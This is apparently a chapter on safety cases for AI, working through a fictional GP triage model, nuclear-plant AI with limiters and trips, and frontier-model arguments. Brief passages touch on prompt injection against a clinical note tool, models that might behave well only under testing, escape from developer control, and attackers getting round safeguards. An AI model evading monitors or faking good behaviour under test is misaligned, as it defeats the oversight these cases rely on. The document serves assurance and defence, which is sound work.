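Waymo's record is useful evidence partly because car crashes are hard to overlook. Mistakes by a medical language model are easier to miss. A patient who waits too long for care on the model's advice may recover anyway, or may fall ill weeks later without anyone connecting the illness to the advice.

The worked example in this section is a fictional language model, called the sorter, that reads patients' written requests to a general practice and sorts them by urgency. Its figures are assumptions unless they come from a named source.

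Real practices have good reason to want something like it. According to *AI Triage in Primary Care*, online requests to practices in England rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to a monthly peak of 8.3 million two years later.

### The intended use

Suppose a practice gets 500 online requests a week, of which ten are urgent. Its staff used to read them in order of arrival and reached each one within four hours. The sorter now gives every request one of three labels:

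- **Emergency:** a clinician phones the patient immediately.
- **Same day:** a clinician reads the request within an hour.
- **Routine:** a clinician reads the request by the end of the next working day.

The first two count as urgent in the safety case. The operating domain is requests in English from adults, sent while the practice is open. All other requests go straight to staff. The sorter doesn't reply to patients or suggest a diagnosis.

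The number of triage labels in a test affects the evidence it provides. The lack of a same-day option distorted the tests of ChatGPT Health and similar models. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) uses six levels, from life-threatening to no action needed. However, more levels also give clinicians more to disagree about.

Keeping a language model within its intended use can be difficult. Britain's medical-device regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, where companies try out products and regulatory ideas under its guidance. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, including TORTUS, which listens to consultations and writes the notes. About 39 per cent of real-world notes included output outside the intended purpose without active guardrails, and 20 per cent still did with them. According to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*,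 the companies carried out all the tests and analysis themselves.

The sorter can avoid most of this problem because ordinary software can reject any output except the three labels, but staff then get no explanation. If the company later adds a line such as "possible kidney infection", the product has begun to suggest diagnoses and needs a new safety case.

### The hazard log

| Hazard | Possible cause | Main control |
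|---|---|---|
| The sorter marks an urgent request routine | Unusual wording, or a symptom the patient left out | Fixed questions about danger signs on the request form |
| It marks too many routine requests urgent | An overcautious model, or patients who learn which words get a faster reply | A limit on false alarms |
| Staff respond late to a correct label | A busy afternoon with no clinician free | A named clinician for each shift |
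| Staff read the routine list carelessly | Months of correct labels | Checks on how staff review the list |
| A request gets no label | A software failure | Unlabelled requests go to the top of the list |
| The model's behaviour changes | An update by the supplier | A fixed version, tested again before any change |

The first hazard is worst on a Friday. A request that the sorter wrongly marks routine at 4 p.m. might wait until Monday evening.

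Two NHS standards in England already call for much of this work. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, who must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use the systems. Both are necessary here because the company can test the model but can't know whether a particular practice has a clinician free on Friday afternoon. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log for products that NHS England must authorise for release.

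NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but health bodies currently only have to "have regard" to them. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow for stricter duties, including on IT suppliers, and NHS England expects these to apply to future versions of the standards.

The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, before large language models were in medical use. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them identified important gaps, including AI governance. Its consultation on a revision ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. For now, a company that complies with both standards may still have to work out for itself what evidence an AI model needs.

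### The claims and their acceptance criteria

```
CLAIM: In its intended use, the sorter makes harm from delayed
       care no more likely than the practice's old method did,
       and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable
|
+-- CLAIM 1: It rarely marks an urgent request routine
|      CRITERION: fewer than 1 in 100, with 95% confidence
|      EVIDENCE: a silent trial on real requests
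|
+-- CLAIM 2: This is true for every group of patients
|      CRITERION: the same limit in each of six groups
|      EVIDENCE: a separate sample for each group
|
+-- CLAIM 3: It does not swamp staff with false alarms
|      CRITERION: at most 10% of routine requests marked urgent
|      EVIDENCE: the silent trial
|
+-- CLAIM 4: Staff act on the labels in time
|      CRITERION: 95% of urgent requests opened within an hour
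|      EVIDENCE: a supervised trial in practices
|
+-- CLAIM 5: A software failure does not delay urgent care
|      CRITERION: staff see unlabelled requests in ten minutes
|      EVIDENCE: staged failures
|
+-- CLAIM 6: The company and practices find misses and act on them
       CRITERION: agreed limits for suspending use
       EVIDENCE: the monitoring plan and tests of it
```

In a silent trial, the sorter labels real requests but nobody at the practice sees the labels, so patients get their usual care.

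Claim 3 is necessary because a model that marked every request urgent would satisfy the first two. At the 10 per cent limit, the practice would get 49 false alarms a week alongside ten real ones, which staff could probably cope with. At 30 per cent there would be 147 false alarms, and staff might start to ignore the label.

The 1 per cent limit in claim 1 needs its own justification. If every practice in England used the sorter, and 2 per cent of 8.3 million monthly requests were urgent, then at a 1 per cent miss rate the sorter would mark 1,660 urgent requests as routine every month. Most of those patients might come to no harm, but the company would have to show why it couldn't reasonably do better.

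When the safety case compares the sorter with the old method, it has to compare the longest waits as well as the average. Staff used to reach every request within four hours. With the sorter, they reach most urgent requests within one hour, but an urgent request that the sorter misses may wait more than a day. The average wait for urgent patients can therefore fall while a few wait far longer than before.

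Misses also differ in severity. Participants in the Airlock wanted acceptance criteria to combine the frequency of errors with their severity, so the company might set a stricter limit of 1 in 1,000 for emergencies. To show that it meets this limit, the company would need 2,995 emergencies without a miss. If one request in 500 is an emergency, finding that many would take about 1.5 million requests. The company would do better to start the form with a fixed question about symptoms such as chest pain, and tell anyone who answers yes to call an ambulance.

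### How many requests does the trial need?

If the model misses none of 299 urgent requests, its miss rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the zero-failure formula. The company could also plan a larger trial that allows three misses.

| Misses allowed | Urgent requests needed | All requests needed, if 2% are urgent | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
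|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 14,950 | 22% | 74% |
| 3 | 773 | 38,650 | 46% | 99% |

The larger trial is no easier for a bad model to pass, but it is much less likely to reject a good one.

Collecting the requests is quick. Thirty practices that each receive 500 requests a week would receive 15,000 in one week, although the company should spread the sample over a year to include winter infections and summer allergies. Deciding which requests were really urgent is slower. If three GPs each spend one minute reading each of the 14,950 requests, the work takes about 750 hours in total, and the larger trial takes more than 1,900.

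Two shortcuts would save this time but bias the result. If the GPs read only the requests that the sorter marked urgent, they will never find an urgent request that it missed. If the company collects urgent requests from patients who later went to hospital by ambulance, it will probably get too many obvious cases and too few subtle ones.

The company needs 299 urgent requests from each patient group. If a group sends 5 per cent of all requests, and 2 per cent of those are urgent, the company has to collect 299,000 requests to get 299 urgent ones from that group. The GPs need to read only the group's 14,950 requests, but that takes another 750 hours. People who use online consultations tend to be younger, richer and better educated, according to a review that *AI Triage in Primary Care* cites. The company is therefore likely to have the least data on some of the patients it most needs to check.

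Testing several groups also makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.1 per cent in all six groups, and the samples don't overlap. With 299 urgent requests per group and no misses allowed, the model would pass in all six groups only 17 per cent of the time. With 773 requests and up to three misses allowed per group, it would pass in all six 95 per cent of the time.

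The company could accept a looser limit for small groups, such as 3 per cent, which requires only 99 urgent requests without a miss. It would then have to state in the safety case that the evidence for those patients is weaker. Data from abroad might help, though requests from another health system may differ in ways that affect the result. The Airlock explored using foreign data for a skin-cancer product, for which British data on some skin tones was scarce.

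### Who decides what was urgent?

The trial is informative only if the GPs' judgements are a good reference standard. The three GPs should read each request separately, without seeing the sorter's label or each other's answers. They will sometimes disagree, and how the company handles this can decide whether the sorter passes. The table shows constructed results for 1,000 requests.

| GPs who called the request urgent | Requests | Marked urgent by the sorter |
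|---|---|---|
| All three | 12 | 12 |
| Two | 10 | 9 |
| One | 18 | 9 |
| None | 960 | 85 |

If only unanimous cases count as urgent, the sorter missed none of 12. If two votes are enough, it missed one of 22, or 4.5 per cent. If one vote is enough, it missed ten of 40, or 25 per cent. Because the miss rate depends on the rule, the company must choose the rule before the trial. Dropping the disputed requests would be the worst choice, because mistakes are most likely on them.

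A majority rule is reasonable for claim 1, as long as the company separately reports the 18 requests in which only one GP saw a danger. The company could also ask two more GPs to read those 18. If they often agree with the GP who saw a danger, the original panel was missing urgent cases too.

Published studies vary a lot in how clinicians set the right answers. Three physicians set them independently for the ChatGPT Health test, as AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* notes. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, a doctor and a psychologist separately rated 227 patient queries and settled their disagreements at a meeting. Recording only the agreed answers can make the data look more certain than the raters were, so the company should also keep the original ratings. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online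 Symptom Checkers* found that as few as one clinician set the right answers in some earlier studies.

The panel is also limited because it sees only what the patient wrote. If someone reports back pain but doesn't mention numbness that suggests a damaged spinal nerve, all three GPs and the sorter may classify the request as routine, and the trial would record a correct answer. To find these cases, the company has to check what happened to at least a sample of patients. Outcomes aren't a perfect standard either, since some people go to an emergency department without needing emergency treatment.

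The same panel should assess the practice's old method of sorting requests by hand. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, which compares 23 language models, warns that human triage is itself an imperfect standard for judging an automated system. A system that missed 1 per cent of urgent requests would be an improvement if the practice's staff had missed 3 per cent, but worse if they had missed 0.3 per cent.

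### What could defeat the case?

The most serious defeater is that a patient may not mention an important symptom. Bean and colleagues found that people using a chatbot often left out necessary information, and there is no reason to expect better from a web form. Fixed questions about danger signs partly address this, but the company needs to test them with patients, because someone in pain may skip or misunderstand them.

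Another defeater is that the trial may not resemble real use. In the Airlock, TORTUS tested a guardrail against prompt injection, in which a user writes instructions to manipulate the model. The guardrail significantly reduced output outside the intended purpose in virtual tests, but had no significant effect in real use because doctors weren't trying to manipulate the product. That seems at odds with the fall from 39 to 20 per cent, unless other guardrails also contributed to the fall.

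The sorter's users are different because patients have a reason to exaggerate. Once people discover that certain words get them a phone call within minutes, more may use those words. A silent trial can't reveal this, since the patients in it gain nothing from a label, so the company has to watch the number of false alarms after release.

A third doubt is whether the clinicians who read the routine list will catch any misses, as they are supposed to. At the 1 per cent limit, a practice with ten urgent requests a week would have one miss every ten weeks, among about 4,400 routine requests. Few people stay alert for something so rare. TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989 in real use, and participants in an Airlock workshop noted that users may check less carefully as they come to trust a reliable product.

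The safety case therefore can't assume that human review will stay equally effective. The Airlock discussed review time and the amount of editing as indirect signs of attention. For the sorter, a practice could measure how long clinicians spend on each routine request. It could also occasionally add an urgent test request, kept clearly separate from real patients' records, and see whether they notice that it is urgent. If clinicians catch only half of these, the case should assume that their review catches no more than half of the urgent requests sorted as routine.

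### When must the practice stop using it?

The case should fix the conditions for suspending the sorter before anyone depends on it. For the 30 practices, they might be:

- The company confirms five or more misses in one week. All the practices stop.
- A miss contributes to a death or permanent injury. All the practices stop until the company knows whether it could happen again.
- Staff at one practice open fewer than 95 per cent of urgent requests within an hour, two weeks in a row. That practice stops.
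- The supplier changes or withdraws the model before the company has tested the replacement. All the practices stop.

The limit of five is based on how many misses the company would expect to confirm each week. The 30 practices receive about 300 urgent requests a week, so a 1 per cent miss rate means three misses. If the company learns of half of them, it will confirm 1.5 a week on average. At that rate, it would confirm five or more by chance in about 2 per cent of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the miss rate doubled, the company would take more than five weeks on average to reach the limit, and the sorter would have missed about 30 urgent requests by then.

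The calculation depends heavily on how many misses the company hears about. If it hears of only one in ten, five reports in a week would indicate a very serious problem, and a smaller problem could go unnoticed for months. In the National Commission's call for evidence, which the MHRA ran last winter, healthcare professionals said that workload leads to underreporting of safety incidents, and some did not know that the MHRA's Yellow Card reporting scheme covers AI devices (MHRA, 2026). The company should therefore search for misses itself, for example by checking which patients with a routine label were in hospital within three days.

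Suspending the sorter also requires enough staff to go back to reading requests in order of arrival. If a practice has cut staff because of the sorter, suspending the sorter may be more dangerous than continuing to use it, which would make the suspension rules useless.

### The rules in Britain, the EU and the United States

A tool that ranks patients by clinical urgency almost certainly has a medical purpose, so device law would apply as well as the NHS standards.

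| Rules or programme | What they mean for the sorter | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002, Great Britain | It is a medical device, possibly in the lowest class | In force; the MHRA plans to consult on classification in 2027 |
| British rules on monitoring devices after sale | The company must monitor performance and safety in use | In force; unclear on what to monitor in AI |
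| British change control plans | The company could agree some updates in advance | Not yet formally part of the law; draft MHRA guidance due this month |
| AI Airlock | The company could test its monitoring methods with the regulator | Third phase open for applications |
| EU device law, which also applies in Northern Ireland | It would probably be in a higher class and need a notified body | In force; AI Act duties for such products start in August 2028 |
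| US device law | It would probably need FDA authorisation | In force |

The British classification is the weakest point. Manufacturers can put a device in the lowest class, Class I, on the market by declaring that it complies, and experts advising the Airlock noted that nobody verifies its intended purpose at that stage. A company could therefore sell the sorter without anyone outside the company checking the 299 requests or any other evidence. EU law is stricter with software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. In the United States, some software that supports clinicians is exempt, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. The sorter would probably not qualify, because it decides which requests clinicians read first and gives no reasons.

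British rules are likely to change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the MHRA set up in 2025, published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission found that manufacturers declare many AI products to be Class I, which leaves the products' risks and benefits poorly understood. It thinks some of these products may need more oversight before use.

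The Commission's best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would work under close supervision until evidence from real use showed that it was safe. This approach suits the sorter well. After the silent trial, staff could see its labels but would still read every request within four hours. The practice would let routine requests wait until the next day only once the miss rate was low enough. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring, public information on the safety of each device, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

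The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but most of the detail is still to come. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a full timetable is due by spring 2027. The government has promised to explore staged authorisation, but not to introduce it. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) says the consultation on classification will begin next year. The third phase of the Airlock will focus on monitoring after release, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*.

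The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. Among patients and the public, 77 per cent thought the current framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65 per cent of industry respondents found it restrictive to some degree. Yet in every main group, including industry, most respondents said the requirements for clinical evidence were not sufficient. Some may have meant that the requirements are too weak, and others that they are too vague. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages don't represent the British public or the whole industry. The responses suggest that companies would accept a clearer standard of evidence, even if they want a faster route to market.

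### What evidence exists already?

The company could start with HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. A group of 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, helped to build it. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic, and some test whether a model recognises an emergency. The model being tested writes the next reply, and another model scores it against criteria written for that conversation. There are more than 48,000 criteria in total.

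HealthBench is a much better test of medical conversation than a licensing exam, and the company could use it to choose a model, but it offers little support for claim 1. The sorter produces a label, while HealthBench scores a written reply, which can make up points lost for a dangerous omission by being thorough elsewhere. HealthBench's questions are also public, so later models may have seen them in training.

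Tests closer to the sorter's task are often far too small. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, compared two chatbots with the NHS's online symptom checker on ten simulated cases. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, but by the zero-failure formula, that result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 45 per cent. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* used 150 invented messages, 50 of them emergencies. ChatGPT underestimated four emergencies in the first round, so the miss rate could be as high as about 17 per cent. It got 49 of the 50 right in the second round, so its answers changed between attempts. That model is now old, but testing a newer one would take just as many cases.

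*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of a language model in everyday primary care, covering 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to review their notes during the visit and warn them about possible mistakes. Independent physicians looked for errors in a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

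The Penda study is strong evidence that a language model can help clinicians in real clinics. It is also relevant to claim 4, because staff made full use of the warnings only after the clinics actively encouraged them to. But the study found no statistically significant difference in how patients reported feeling afterwards, and staff from OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the research. Every Penda patient also saw a clinician during the visit, whereas the sorter determines who has to wait for one. A safety case for the sorter that relies on the Penda results therefore needs to explain why they would still hold.

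Regulators have often accepted much less evidence than the sorter's case would contain. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023. Nearly half of the summaries did not state the study design, and about 95 per cent gave no demographic information. Six reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. The FDA may have seen more evidence than the summaries contain, and many of the devices do narrow jobs such as measuring an organ on a scan. But a hospital that reads only the summary usually can't tell whether a device works for patients like its own, which claim 2 is meant to establish.

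## What can be argued when the AI component cannot be shown to be reliable?

The sorter in the medical example had to miss fewer than 1 in 100 urgent requests. A system that shuts down a nuclear reactor may have to fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, which is much harder to show for an AI component. In its March 2026 report for the nuclear regulator ONR, Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. Adelard doesn't rule out AI at nuclear sites, but recommends arguing that the whole system is safe even though the AI will sometimes be wrong.

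### Why testing the AI is not enough

The British nuclear industry justifies software by showing that the developers followed good practice at every stage and by having independent assessors check the finished product. Adelard finds both difficult for AI. Experts haven't agreed on what good practice is, and following it removes fewer faults than it does in hand-written code, because nobody can trace a design decision through to a trained model's behaviour. Independent assessors can often only test the model from the outside.

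Testers can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Even a 10-by-10-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has more possible versions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Testing near the boundaries was enough for the thermostat, but it isn't enough here, because a trained model may fail on an input between two it handled correctly.

The zero-failure formula applies however many possible inputs a system has and however complicated it is, so about 30,000 independent, realistic trials without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. But a protection system has to work when something has gone wrong, and there are few records of real plant faults to test it on. Adelard adds that a person usually has to check each answer. Testing can therefore support a modest claim about a routine task, but rarely a strong one about accident conditions.

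### Failures that do no harm

The simplest system-level argument is that nothing dangerous happens when the AI is wrong. Suppose a model predicts when pumps will need maintenance, and the plant keeps its existing inspection schedule. If the model fails to flag a worn bearing, the scheduled inspection still takes place. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) puts uses like this first.

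The main evidence needed is that the AI can't interfere with anything that keeps the plant safe. Engineers have to show what the AI is connected to, who reads its output and what they do differently as a result. If managers skip inspections because the model rates a pump as healthy, the argument no longer holds. The model must also be right often enough to be useful, since frequent false alarms could distract operators.

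An AI could also monitor the plant for faults and shut it down early, with the conventional shutdown system kept as a backup. If the AI misses a fault, the conventional system acts as it did before. But the AI can introduce false alarms, each of which stops the plant, so the safety case needs evidence of how often they happen.

Regulators in other countries are looking at similar uses. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants in a Nuclear Energy Agency exercise wrote a mock safety case for an AI that monitors a power plant in real time.

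### Outputs confined to a safe range

When the AI controls something, conventional equipment can restrict it to outputs that are all safe. The example below uses invented figures.

Water cools a tank of hot radioactive liquid. The water enters the cooling circuit at 25 °C and must leave below 60 °C. The liquid gives off between 2,100 and 4,200 kilowatts of heat. The pump currently runs at a constant 50 litres per second, so the water leaves at anything from 35 to 45 °C, and these swings wear out the pipes. The operator wants to install an AI that uses hundreds of sensor readings to predict the heat and adjusts the flow to keep the water leaving at 45 °C.

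A conventional limiter keeps the flow between 40 and 60 litres per second, whatever the AI requests.

```
outlet temperature = inlet temperature + heat / (4.2 × flow)

most heat, lowest flow allowed:   25 + 4,200 / (4.2 × 40) = 50 °C
most heat, flow of 25:            25 + 4,200 / (4.2 × 25) = 65 °C  (too hot)
least heat, lowest flow allowed:  25 + 2,100 / (4.2 × 40) = 37.5 °C
```

The safety argument depends mainly on the first result, that even the AI's worst possible request leaves the water 10 degrees below its limit. The evidence is the heat calculation and tests of the limiter and pump, with no accuracy figure for the AI.

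The engineers also have to consider sequences of requests. If the AI kept switching its request between 40 and 60 litres per second, the temperature could swing by about 8 degrees at full heat, even though each flow is safe on its own. The limiter must therefore restrict how fast the flow can change.

The limiter could fail too, so the plant needs an independent trip, a conventional device that starts a backup pump if the water reaches 55 °C. Suppose the limiter fails once in 1,000 years on average and the trip fails 1 in every 1,000 times it is needed. Even if the AI always requests a dangerously low flow, the water will overheat only about once in a million years. But if one in ten limiter failures also disables the trip, perhaps because they share a power supply, the water will overheat about once in 10,000 years. Evidence that the limiter and the trip are independent therefore matters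 far more than another test of the AI.

Showing that the AI is safely confined doesn't justify using it. As Adelard points out, a random number generator with the same limits would be just as safe. To show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the operator must also show that the AI is better than the conventional alternatives.

The limits can remove much of the AI's benefit. To keep the water at 45 °C when the heat is lowest, the AI would have to reduce the flow to 25 litres per second. The limiter prevents this because the same flow would be dangerous at full heat. The water leaves at 37.5 °C, and the temperature swing shrinks from 10 degrees to 7.5 instead of disappearing. If an ordinary controller that reacts to the outlet temperature does as well, there is no good argument for using the AI.

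### A monitor with a fallback

The operator could get more benefit by lowering the minimum flow to 25 and relying on the trip, which would start the backup pump and disconnect the AI. Even a working limiter could then let through a dangerous flow requested by the AI, so the risk would depend on how often the AI requested one. If the AI set off the trip ten times a year, the water would overheat about once a century.

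A simple rule can cap this risk. If staff must disconnect the AI for the rest of the year after its second trip, the water will overheat no more than about once in 500 years, however bad the AI is. The safety case then needs evidence that the trip acts quickly enough, that staff follow the rule, and that the plant can run safely without the AI.

This monitor works because temperature is easy to measure. A conventional program usually can't check whether an AI has correctly identified a crack in a photograph. Monitoring is more practical when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, an AI could propose hundreds of designs for a component, and engineers could test each one in a validated simulation. Even a high failure rate might be acceptable, because the simulation would reject bad designs before anyone built them.

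Developers sometimes propose to monitor the AI's confidence score instead, or to use software that detects unfamiliar inputs. Adelard advises against relying heavily on either. A confidence score doesn't reliably measure how likely the AI is to be right, and both methods usually depend on the same training data as the AI, so they can fail in the same situations as the AI does.

A monitor may also check for only some of the AI's errors. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a proposed system for sorting nuclear waste, in which an AI picks out certain items by sight and currently detects about 80 per cent of them. A gamma detector that doesn't use AI then checks the radioactivity of those items. This can reveal that the AI picked out the wrong item, but it won't find the items the AI missed unless something also measures the remaining waste. The existing manual process has sent no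 waste to the wrong place, and the operators want to maintain that record, so their safety case has to explain how they will find the missed items.

### Human supervision

A person watching the AI is a safeguard only if they can notice a failure, know how to respond and have time to do so. Suppose the cooling water would overheat four minutes after a bad request, and the operators respond in time in nine out of ten drills. They would then fail 100 times as often as the trip.

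Those drills may also make the operators look better than they are, because people are alert when they expect a problem. Like the clinicians who read the sorter's routine list, operators may become less careful as they come to trust the AI. The best evidence would therefore come from unannounced, simulated failures during long periods of normal work. Without it, the supervisor may become what Adelard calls a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

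ONR's other example is an AI that examines X-ray images of welds. A radiographer would review the images in which the AI finds serious defects, but only a sample of those it clears. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90 per cent of serious defects with 95 per cent confidence. Under the zero-failure formula, the AI could meet this target by detecting 29 out of 29 serious defects. Even this test may take time, because good manufacturing produces few defects.

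An AI that only just met the target would miss one serious defect in ten. If the radiographer checked 5 per cent of the cleared images, they would see about one in 20 of the missed defects. Sampling could eventually reveal that the AI had got worse, but it would be very unlikely to catch any particular bad weld. The safety case would have to rely on other safeguards, such as pressure tests and leak detection.

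ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, but says this is not a formal regulatory position.

### Copies that fail together

Engineers often guard against failures by installing two devices. If each fails on 1 demand in 100, and they fail independently, both will fail on only 1 in 10,000. Two identical copies of an AI don't provide this protection because they will normally give the same wrong answer to the same input, so both will fail on 1 demand in 100.

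Developers can train the second copy on different data, or on the same data in a different order. Adelard warns that these changes have unpredictable effects, and both copies may still fail because of the same wrong labels or missing requirement. The developers therefore have to test both copies on the same cases and count how often they fail together. If each copy fails on 10 of 1,000 cases and six of those failures are shared, the pair's failure rate is 6 in 1,000, only a little better than one copy alone.

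### How European aviation regulators approach the problem

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) puts more emphasis on evidence about the AI component. Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback initial regulatory guidance machine learning algorithms aircraft systems* (2021) describes EASA's idea of **learning assurance**, in which the developer justifies the training data and learning process and shows that the model performs adequately on unseen data.

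In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them under human oversight, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance on more advanced automation, in which the human may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August.

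The two approaches overlap considerably. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that evidence about the AI must be linked to the safety assessment of the aviation system. It also suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The same reasoning would let engineers use an unreliable AI to propose designs.

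The difference matters most when nobody can confine or check the AI's output. Learning assurance could then provide some of the missing evidence, but the limits on testing would still apply. EASA says introducing AI can't lower safety expectations, so learning assurance alone is unlikely to be enough where a wrong output could destroy an aircraft.

### Which uses can be justified?

Some uses of AI carry a risk that none of these safeguards can remove, but may still be safer than the alternative. Suppose a job in a contaminated room exposes a worker to 2 units of radiation. A robot could do the job instead, but if it breaks down, retrieving it exposes a worker to 10 units. The robot reduces the average dose if it breaks down on fewer than one job in five. Fourteen independent trials without a breakdown would show with 95 per cent confidence that the breakdown rate is below this threshold,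 which is enough if breakdowns cause no other harm. Comparing the risks of the whole job therefore lowers the reliability the AI needs to a level the operator can test.

The table applies the same reasoning to other uses.

| Use of AI | Can an operator justify it now? |
|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance while inspections continue | Probably, if staff don't start to rely on it for safety |
| Proposing designs that engineers verify | Yes, if the verification is reliable without the AI |
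| Adjusting a process within fixed safe limits | Yes, if the AI is better than a conventional controller |
| Shutting down a plant early, with a conventional system behind it | Possibly, if false alarms are rare |
| Inspecting welds or sorting waste | Only if other safeguards deal with what the AI misses |
| Controlling several connected systems with little supervision | No, unless physical barriers or other limits make every possible action safe |
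| Continuing to learn while in use | No, unless the plant can tolerate anything the AI might learn to do |
| Acting as the only protection against a serious accident | No |

These answers could change as assurance methods improve. Adelard outlines a programme in which regulators accept the first AI components for less critical functions within one to five years. Systems for control rooms would follow in three to ten years, depending on industry interest and the pace of research.

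## Can a developer make a safety case for a general-purpose model?

A nuclear plant operator can use a conventional trip system to guard against failures of an unreliable AI because the operator knows what the AI controls. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know this, since one customer may use the model to summarise contracts and another may connect it to a hospital's records.

A safety case for a general-purpose model lacks the usual starting points. Engineers build an aircraft's control system to a specification, but developers find out what a large model can do only after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out. The model's operating domain isn't stable either, because customers keep adding tools and instructions. And the worst harms people fear from these models haven't happened yet, so nobody can calculate their rate from past accidents the way Waymo did for injuries.

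Developers organise the safety case for a general-purpose model around harms instead of uses. They pick a few possible catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and argue that each is unlikely even if, as Buhl and colleagues put it, many people can use the model in open-ended ways. Such a case doesn't cover ordinary mistakes like a wrong drug dose.

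### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out the main arguments in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), and Buhl and colleagues described similar ones the same year.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Main evidence | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to make it | Tests of dangerous capabilities, with safeguards off | The model passes the tests, or they become too easy to show its limits |
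| Safeguards | The model could cause the harm, but filters, monitoring and access controls prevent it | Simulated attacks on the safeguards | Attackers find a cheap way round, or get a copy of the model without safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but won't | Tests and audits of how it behaves | The model misbehaves, or may be behaving well only because it is being tested |

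Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument for much more powerful systems, based on the judgement of AI advisers shown to be credible. This only moves the problem to the advisers, because somebody first has to show that they are credible.

A developer can combine the arguments. Inability is the simplest, because if a model can't do something, the developer doesn't have to rely on a filter or the model's intentions to prevent it. It is also the first argument to stop holding as AI becomes more capable.

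### Inability, and how it expires

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written with staff of the UK AI Security Institute, shows how to build an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer describes ways in which the model could cause serious harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for them, decides how to run the tests, and connects the results back to the harm. A simplified version might look like this:

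```
CLAIM: The model doesn't add unacceptable risk of cyberattacks
|
+-- CLAIM: The list of ways it could do so is complete enough
|      EVIDENCE: expert workshops, records of past attacks
|
+-- CLAIM: An unskilled attacker can't use it to break into
    a company's network
    |
    +-- CLAIM: The test network is no harder than a real one
    |      EVIDENCE: review by security experts
    |
    +-- CLAIM: The test brought out the model's full ability
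    |      EVIDENCE: good tools, large computing budget, no filters
    |
    +-- CLAIM: The model can't break into the test network
           EVIDENCE: repeated attempts, all unsuccessful
```

The test tasks in an inability argument should be at least as easy as the real attack, because a model could fail a harder task and still carry out the attack. This reverses the usual logic of testing, in which a driverless car, for example, should face conditions at least as hard as real ones.

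A run of failures also has to be long. If the model fails on all of 30 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. An attacker with that success rate who tried 50 times would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance over 50 attempts below 5 per cent, the developer would need about 2,900 consecutive failures. In practice, developers instead look for the model to fail at tasks much easier than the real attack.

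Buhl and colleagues would include a margin in the safety case. In their illustration, the developer sets capability limits far enough below the dangerous level to allow for a year of expected improvements in prompts and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

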